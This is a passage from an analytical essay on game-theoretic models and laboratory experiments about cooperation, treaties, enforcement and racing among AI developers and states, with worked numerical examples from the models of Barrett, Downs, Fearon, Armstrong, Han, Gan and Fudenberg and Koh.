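If one of three signatories left, the other two would give up and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0, so all three stay. With four signatories, one would gain by leaving, because the other three would carry on and its payoff would rise from 1.5 to 3. The only treaty that makes any difference and that no member gains by leaving therefore has three members.

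This argument doesn't depend on the number of countries. With ten countries, the treaty of three yields 22.5 in total, which is 30% of the 75 that full cooperation would bring. With a hundred, the treaty still has three members and yields 3% of what full cooperation would. Barrett concludes from both of his models that such treaties can do little to improve on having no treaty when many countries share a resource.

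Raising the cost of effort makes the treaty larger but less useful. If effort costs 9.5, a treaty benefits its members only when all ten countries join, so all ten sign and each gains just 0.5. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that each country gains little from the treaty.

AI differs from Barrett's model in ways that partly help cooperation. Only a few states and companies can train frontier systems, and three signatories out of four is much better than three out of a hundred. Barrett's model also assumes that the benefit depends on everyone's combined effort. If it depends instead on whoever does the least (a "weakest-link" good), a country that leaves destroys the benefit for itself as well, so a treaty among similar countries can include them all. But a country that expects to gain a decisive lead by training a dangerous system while the rest hold back has a reason to leave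 that countries in Barrett's model do not.

### When compliance proves little

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. Some scholars of international law have concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They argue that violations usually come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments can't control, and that the right responses are help, consultation and openness.

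Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answer with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make very few, although hers has lost three quarters of its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

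Governments also choose which agreements to make, so they may keep their treaties because they agree only to what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty's demands go beyond what states would have done without it, and they argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value each period at 0.95 times the one before. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

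Downs and colleagues find some support in the history of arms control. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required fewer launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Later agreements on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arsenals brought real cuts with little enforcement. They accept these agreements as possible exceptions, but suspect that the cuts owed much to the political collapse of the Soviet system.

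Their argument works better as a warning than as a general law. It applies to prisoner's dilemmas, and they concede that it "fizzles" if such games are much rarer in regulation than game theorists assume. Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. Still, anyone who counts kept promises on AI safety has to ask what the promises required. A company that promises to publish a safety framework of its own design may be able to comply fully without changing its behavior in any other way.

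### Bargaining before enforcement

Before the parties can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one. The many possible limits on AI development favour different parties. A freeze at present levels favours the leader, while a common ceiling that the leader has nearly reached lets the others catch up.

Fearon models cooperation in two stages. In the first, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives in, and both go without the benefits of an agreement in the meantime. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. Patience helps in the second stage, because the threat of future retaliation deters patient states from breaking the deal. But it also makes states hold out longer in the first stage, because they care more about the terms they will live with for a long time and mind the wait less.

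In one of his examples, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. If they are more patient and discount by only 2%, the same formula gives an average of five years. Patience could therefore be a handicap in AI safety, where a sincere agreement can come too late.

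Fearon also finds that states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will soon disappear. A race that might end in a decisive lead should have this effect, because nobody wants to spend the remaining time haggling. But the same short horizon makes the agreement harder to keep.

Trade talks fit his account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators ignored their own deadlines and made the key concessions only when the US government's authority from Congress was about to run out. His main simplification is that the states can choose between only two deals. If they can agree on something in between, they may settle at once, though they may still stall when each is unsure how badly the other needs an agreement.

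Fearon adds that states that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously. They may talk about how to make monitoring work, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Hard bargaining over the details of an AI agreement would be mildly encouraging, because it would suggest that the parties expected the terms to bind them.

### Substitutes for an enforcer

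Several measures can change the payoffs in Barrett's model without a world government. In the example, once at least three countries have signed, an outsider loses 1.5 by joining, because it gives up 2.5 and gets back only 1 from its own effort. A penalty of more than 1.5 for staying out therefore brings in the fourth country, then the fifth, and eventually all of them.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a penalty of this kind for climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the club, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members. A similar club for AI might share advanced chips, cloud computing and access to customers only among countries that meet its safety rules. The club needs to control something outsiders want and can't easily get elsewhere, so it would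 have less influence over a country that makes its own chips.

Members can also pay outsiders to join. Three signatories would gain 1 each from a fourth country's effort, or 3 in total, so they could cover the 1.5 it would lose by joining and still gain. If they share the payment equally, each of the three ends up with 1. But any one of them could then get 3 by leaving, if the other three continued. So side payments enlarge the treaty only if something else, such as a penalty, keeps the original members from leaving.

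Another device is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. If all ten countries must ratify, each gets 7.5 if they all do and nothing if any refuses, so every country should ratify. But if nine ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine will be tempted to renegotiate, because they can still get 6.5 each by going ahead without it. The tenth country would then get 9, so it will refuse if it foresees this.

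Robert Keohane and other political scientists argued in the 1980s that international institutions make cooperation easier between states with no government above them. As Fearon summarises the argument, institutions bring the same parties together regularly and help them see what the others are doing, so that threats of retaliation work. Under the condition above, an institution that cuts the detection lag from four rounds to one lowers the necessary weight on the future from 0.84 to 0.5. It might also catch the errors that start feuds. A coordinating body could do this for AI without the power to command anyone, provided the parties let it monitor them.

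### Who bears the cost of punishing

All of this assumes that somebody punishes the cheater. Suppose nine of ten countries keep a treaty and the tenth stops. Its effort was worth 1 to each of the others, and a country that imposes a sanction strong enough to bring it back loses 2. The nine together would gain 9 and lose 2, but the country imposing the sanction would gain only 1 and lose 2, so none has enough reason to act. Punishment is itself a public good, and social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

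Downs and colleagues describe a case where detection alone achieved little. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval arms treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War, and domestic politics prevented an effective response to those that officials knew of or suspected.

The parties could treat a failure to punish as another violation, so that anyone who shirks also risks future losses. This works in theory, but everyone must see who shirked and agree that punishment was due. It is simpler to leave punishment to a party that gains from it. The World Trade Organization authorises an injured country to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions. Under the old rules the accused country could block this decision alone, and members used sanctions only once. Since the 1990s it has no longer been able to do so. Downs and colleagues think states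 would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without the stronger enforcement.

A large country may also punish cheaters on everyone's behalf, as in Olson's privileged group. The United States has used its own laws to enforce fishery and wildlife agreements. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two of the leading scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise, object that such sanctions look illegitimate because only major powers can impose them. Such sanctions are also of little use when the major power itself cheats.

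Ordinary people in laboratory experiments will often pay to punish free riders, but a government has to justify the sacrifice at home, so the form of punishment matters a great deal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players punish defection by defecting themselves. For AI developers, that would mean going back to racing, which endangers everyone, including the punisher and those who kept the agreement. A state that signed because it fears catastrophe may be too afraid to retaliate this way, and a cheater could count on that. Cutting off a cheater's chips or customers is better targeted, but the suppliers lose sales, and each would rather leave it to another supplier.

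## Formal models of AI races

Models of AI races assume that carelessness benefits a developer by speeding up its work. They specify the competitors, the choices open to each and the value of each outcome, then derive what happens when every competitor responds as well as it can to the others' choices.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

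A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of real researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

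*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because losing hurts more. Extra teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by making its AI riskier.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the runner-up has no incentive to overtake it. If the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to win. Its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ if it wins the race and (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses, so the leader's safety can be at most Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

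Applying the paper's formulas with µ set at 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does the most harm when there are two teams. A team that knows nothing about either side's capabilities faces the same trade-off whether it is ahead or behind, while a team that knows it has a close rival gives up almost all its safety precautions. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risks.

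The pattern has exceptions. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when teams know only their own capability, because the winner among more teams is less likely to have low capability. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own, though never safer than when they know neither their own nor anyone else's.

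The result about knowledge concerns who is ahead and by how much. It is a reason for caution about publishing rankings, but not an argument against inspecting safety work, because teams in this model choose only once and so cannot make promises, check a rival's precautions or respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

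They recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with another method, in which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing the race less bad. Suppose two firms with full enmity each pledge half the prize, and each minds the donations only a fifth as much as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. With µ at 2 and capabilities known, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 25%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49.

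So both firms would want to sign, provided the pledge takes effect only if both do. But the winner may be powerful enough to ignore its promise. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit themselves. Firms may still fail to find one, however.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a simpler model to ask what would make companies cooperate. Two companies each develop responsibly or don't. A company gets *a* if both do, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. If *p* is its confidence that the other will cooperate, it should cooperate when

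*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Cooperation is more likely when trust is high (*p*), the shared upside is large (*a*), a company that cooperates alone loses little (a higher *b*), exploiting the other company's care brings little advantage (a lower *c*), and both companies suffer if neither is careful (a lower *d*).

In the stag hunt from the first section, these payoffs were 3, 0, 2 and 1, and a company needed to be at least 50% confident that its rival would cooperate. Raising *a* by 1 or cutting *c* by 1 lowers that threshold to one third. Raising *b* or cutting *d* by only 0.5 has the same effect, because a company with one-third confidence thinks its rival is twice as likely to defect as to cooperate. When trust is low, then, it may take a smaller change in payoffs to protect a company that cooperates alone, perhaps with a clause that lets it resume development as soon as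 a rival does, than to increase the rewards of joint restraint. These calculations depend on the size of the payoffs, however, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs in their own tables should be relied on. The order alone isn't enough to work out how much trust a company needs.

How do frontier developers score on the five factors in late 2026?

**Trust** has improved, at least in public. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. But voicing support is easy, and rivals can't see the models a company uses only internally.

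Many of the people involved seem to believe the **shared upside** is real. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. It is less clear whether their employers would gain, because slower development also delays revenue.

**Exposure** is probably high. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the industry objects to restraint because a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead.

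The **advantage** of defecting has hardly changed. Gan points out that the White House Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company that speeds up while others hold back keeps whatever it gains.

The **shared downside** of a catastrophe would be enormous, but it affects a company's choice only as far as the company expects one.

On this evidence, people's stated intentions have moved further toward cooperation than the payoffs have.

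Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though in many markets later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader. It also leaves out repeated dealings between companies, which make cooperation easier. Finally, it treats companies as either cooperating or defecting, when they can be responsible to different degrees and may defect unintentionally because they failed to foresee the results of spending little on safety.

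### Promises that carry penalties

In evolutionary models, developers need less foresight because they tend to copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs. Developing safely slightly lowers a player's payoff in every round, and in the main example unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize much larger than everything earned during the race, and two players who finish together share it. An unsafe player may lose everything in a disaster.

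Two unsafe players reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average as long as the risk of disaster is below 33% (1 − 1/1.5). Safe behaviour spreads unaided only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the players would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over.

Penalties for unsafe development are useful only in this middle range of risk. At higher risk they are unnecessary, and at lower risk they leave the players worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator with a blanket rule would have to know the level of risk to avoid over-regulating.

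Their alternative lets players offer each other a pledge of safety before the race. The pledge stands only if both accept it. A player who keeps it can slow down a partner who breaks it, but also loses some speed by doing so. Nobody punishes a player who never pledged. When punishing slows the partner a lot and the punisher only a little, the population ends up with the behaviour that benefits players most across nearly the whole range of risks. Players who openly take risks dominate when the risk is low, those who keep their pledge and punish partners who break it dominate at the lower end of the middle range, and those who are always safe dominate above that. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

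The pledge works without compulsion because the successful pledgers act safely only with others who pledge. They race unsafely against anyone who refuses, so a player can't exploit a careful rival by staying out. For AI companies, the equivalent would be a promise to slow down only if a rival promises the same. Han and colleagues model pledges only between pairs and leave larger groups to later work. If a pledge among ten developers needed everyone's consent, the least willing one could block it.

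Punishment also has to slow the cheat more than it slows the punisher. If it slows both equally, some players still pledge and then cheat. It is hard to see how one AI company could slow another's research without help from chip suppliers.

The larger problem is that the models count a disaster's harm only to the company that causes it. *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the baseline model, makes the risk "personal" to unsafe players. In a newer two-player game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) credits to Domingos and Han, a disaster also wipes out the earnings of the company that had it. This assumption suits a product failure that ruins its maker, but not a catastrophe that harms everyone. A 30% chance of such a catastrophe could hardly be "collectively preferred". If the models counted bystanders' losses, the range in which regulation does harm would shrink and might disappear.

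Apart from their response to pledges, players in these models either always play safe or never do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds an evolutionary model in which strategies depend on what the rival did and on who is ahead. A small set of these strategies was enough to reproduce the choices of human players, who were more often unsafe when behind.

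### How fast competing labs go

Gan's model looks at how fast labs develop AI as it goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab's chance of winning is higher the earlier it finishes.

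Delay is valuable because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures this by how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. Under a common rule for all labs, an extra month is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25% of the hazard, which makes up for getting the profits later. For one of three racing labs, the threshold rises to 8.3%. The lab ignores the two thirds of the hazard that fall on its rivals, which adds 0.5 percentage points, and waiting would lower its odds of winning the prize, which adds 7.5.

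| Regime | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

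Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 75% is not a finding. Gan then set the pull of the prize so that three labs would choose to spend 50%. The model shows what would have to be true for labs to race that hard. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the prize must account for the rest.

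Racing is riskier than the common rule because labs compete for a prize and don't take full account of the hazard they create. The share of the extra risk attributed to competition depends on which cause is removed first. Removing competition first eliminates 91% of the extra risk, but if labs already take full account of the hazard, removing competition eliminates only 39%. The two causes amplify each other, and a policy that weakened either would reduce the risk considerably.

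Racing also reduces the benefit of better safety research. If safety research were 25% more productive and labs kept their original pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing labs respond by raising their spending on capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In Gan's cases with more productive safety research, this response cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Sharing safety knowledge would increase the risk only if the response cancelled more than the whole gain, which doesn't happen in these cases. The political scientists Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe have studied the same trade-off in competition between states. With Eoghan Stafford, they modelled a race to use a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning. Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park examined how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

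Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would fully share the hazard that its own work increased. Real publication falls well short of this because it comes late, leaves some research secret and reaches foreign rivals.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs. Its rivals only partly match its slowdown, and they may even speed up if the slowdown is small and the prize is small compared with what labs keep regardless of who wins. A joint pledge to slow down would not hold, because when all labs keep to the agreed pace, any one of them would gain by going faster. This last conclusion rests on the assumption that labs choose their pace only once, so none can respond if another breaks the pledge.

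### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any moment. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of the top speed of development. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold then face three possibilities:

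- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is what both gain by speeding up together, they can't sustain a lasting slowdown.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by holding back for a while.
- In between, racing and pacing are both stable.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the outcome depends on how each firm expects the other to respond. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing throughout. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

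In the middle range, the threat to start racing again sustains pacing. (*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, examines races in which a firm that stops can't restart.) As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, slow detection weakens the threat, and here a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. The longest detection delay at which firms can sustain pacing depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles that delay. Above the upper boundary, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay, and below the lower one they can't sustain it even with complete openness.

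Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, which is consistent with Gan's finding that such progress speeds up the race. When the safety threshold rises faster, firms that pace themselves by it also develop faster, and they have less to gain by abandoning that pace.

### Where the models part, and what could settle it

In all the models, the danger grows with the difference between winning and losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this difference enmity and Gan calls it the prize, and reducing either one makes developers more careful. In most of the models, more competitors also mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), whom Gan cites, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. The exceptions concern how hard each lab races. Gan finds that if every new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as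 their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

Their main disagreements follow from what they assume:

| Model | Who suffers from a disaster | Can players respond to each other? | Can voluntary restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | No | Not modelled, since teams can't make agreements |
| Han and colleagues | The unsafe player | Yes, by punishing a broken pledge | Yes, if punishment is cheap and effective |
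| Gan | Every lab | No | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Yes, at any time | Yes, if the hazard is high enough and progress is visible soon enough |

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh let teams respond to each other, which means they can also use it to detect a breach. This fits AI companies better for now, since they release models every few months and can change their plans. Publishing capabilities could do harm in the final stage of a race, if companies expected no chance to respond.

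Some of the assumptions could be measured. Embedded evaluators could record how long companies use a model internally before rivals learn what it can do. Companies know how they divide their computing power and could work out how much faster they would go without precautions. Both µ and Han and colleagues' 1.5 are based on that quantity. Under Gan's fitted numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Economists could compare this with how customers move between companies after a new release, though the market for today's models may be a poor guide to the prize at the end of the race.

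The hazard matters most, but nobody can measure it in the same way. It determines whether Fudenberg and Koh's firms race or pace, and whether Han and colleagues' regulator helps or harms. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge's "double-bind", in which people can't predict a new technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then changing course is difficult or impossible.

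## Laboratory experiments on cooperation

Researchers use formal models to work out what developers would do if they weighed every payoff correctly, and experiments to record what people do when paid to play similar games. Most of the players are students and the sums are small, but the experimenter knows the payoffs exactly and can change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with real AI companies.

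### Paying into a common pot

In a typical public goods experiment, four people each get 20 tokens and decide privately how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every member, the same return as in the earlier example of the five developers. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. But a player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they give, whatever the others do.

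John Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1995) reviews the early experiments. People usually began by giving about half of their money to a shared fund, and gave less as the game went on. The assumption that people act selfishly therefore predicts the later rounds better than the first.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) suggest why contributions fall over time in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* They asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, though often a little less than the others did, and about 30% gave nothing in every case. In such a group, contributions fall even though most members are willing to cooperate, because the willing members keep reducing what they give in response to the others. Early cooperation on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that the cooperation will last.

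### Paying to punish

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports an experiment in which players could punish each other. The 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, in groups of four whose members never met again. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay one token to take three from someone else.

When players could not punish each other, 59% gave nothing in the last round. When they could, 78% gave at least half, including 39% who gave everything. 84% of players punished somebody at least once, although a punisher could never benefit if the punished player behaved better afterwards. People are evidently more willing to pay to punish others than the theory of the second-order free-rider problem predicts.

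But each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target, so the group loses four. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008), groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds. Over 10 rounds, groups that could punish earned less than groups that couldn't. Over 50 rounds they earned more, because the threat of punishment was usually enough to sustain cooperation once players had learned to take it seriously. An AI race that lasts only a few years may not leave enough time for this learning.

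Players also punish people who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a ten-round public goods game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In every city, some players punished others who gave more than they did. This was rare in Boston and common in Athens. When punishment was possible, people gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Such punishment was generally more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. A government that thinks safety rules serve its rival might likewise retaliate against whoever promotes them.

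In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them. Players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. This is worrying for AI because any state or large company under sanctions can usually find out who imposed them and retaliate.

### Talk and fines

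Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested talk and fines separately and together in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*. Eight players each had 25 tokens a round to divide between a private account with a fixed return and a shared resource that returned less per token as the group invested more. The group earned the most by investing 36 tokens in the resource, but players who considered only their own earnings would together invest 64. Some versions let players discuss the problem face to face, and some let them pay a fee to fine another player.

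| Rules | Share of the possible gain that groups achieved | Share left after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could fine their members but not talk ended up worse off than groups that could do neither. Their players had not agreed on what anyone should do, so they had no shared standard to enforce, and they spent heavily on fining each other. Groups that could talk but not fine did fairly well, even though in game theory selfish players have no reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces. Groups that agreed on both a plan and a system of fines did best, and they rarely had to use the fines.

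Groups that chose fines may already have been more determined to cooperate. But groups that had the choice and rejected fines achieved only 56%, about the same as those that had one discussion and no choice. For AI developers, this favours negotiating what counts as a breach before penalties. It also suggests that regular meetings are more useful than a single summit.

Players may also come to prefer sanctions after seeing them work. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishment and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, 93% chose it and contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing.

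In this experiment, each group's pot paid only its own members, so people who stayed outside the cooperating group got nothing from it and had a strong reason to move. A company that stays outside a safety club, however, still benefits if the members prevent a catastrophe. The experiment therefore supports a voluntary club of careful developers more strongly if the club reserves some benefit for members, as Nordhaus's climate club would, than if it only produces safety.

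### The least careful player

The minimum-effort game tests the weakest-link case, in which everyone's result depends on whoever does least. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran it for *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* with groups of 14 to 16. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

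Each player earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the rest, so distrust was the only obstacle to everyone choosing 7.

In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. But a single low choice wasted everyone else's effort, so players cut theirs. By the fourth round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth, 72% of players chose 1. When people played in fixed pairs instead, almost all the pairs settled on 7.

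A simplified version of the game with only the choices 1 and 7 shows why group size matters so much. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 otherwise, so it earns more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, a player must be more than 50% confident that the other will choose 7. With 16 players, a player must be more than 95.5% confident in each of the other 15, because 0.955 to the fifteenth power is about one half. With six companies, the number that signed the White House Accord, each would need to be about 87% confident in each of the other five.

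Later experimenters found several ways to prevent or reverse the slide to low effort. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with pairs and slowly added people until each group had 12. Some of these groups kept their effort high, provided that newcomers had seen how the earlier members played. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) worked with groups of four that had already fallen to low effort. Raising the reward for coordinating increased effort in many of these groups, and the size of the raise mattered little in the long run. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-Play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) let nine players each announce their intended effort before choosing. Effort rose, even though the announcements were not binding.

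An agreement on protecting model weights could follow Weber's approach, with two or three companies setting a high standard and others joining after they have seen it kept. Restraint in training dangerous systems is harder to achieve because adding members gradually and making announcements address only distrust, and a developer may gain by defecting even if it trusts the others to comply.

### A shared target and a probable disaster

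*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats Milinski and colleagues' (2008) game about preventing climate change. Six people start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing what they have left, depending on the version.

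A player who gives a fair share of €2 a round ends up with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. At 90%, reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for everyone. Yet only half of the ten groups reached it, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%. Contributions rose with the risk, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst result, because the players pay most of the cost and still face the loss. Agreement that a danger is serious therefore helps, but it was not enough for half of the groups at 90%, even though each had only six players and all of them knew the odds.

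Communication helps here too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Cooperative players then kept cooperating when the group fell behind, but committed free riders did not change. This persistence can make up for a free rider when the group needs to reach a combined total, but not when one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster.

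### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew the threshold for disaster with groups that didn't. Each group had ten players, and each player had 20 chips. Ten of these chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

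Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each player gives 15 chips. A player who instead gives none saves €5.25 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by defecting. The game is a kind of stag hunt in which the threat of disaster deters defection without an enforcer.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. The €0.05 return brings the chip's value to €0.20, so the cheap chips are worth giving but the ones that cost €1 are not. If all ten players reason this way, they give 100 chips in total and disaster is almost certain. Uncertainty therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because each extra chip is worth €2 to the group and the players would all be better off if they gave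 all 200.

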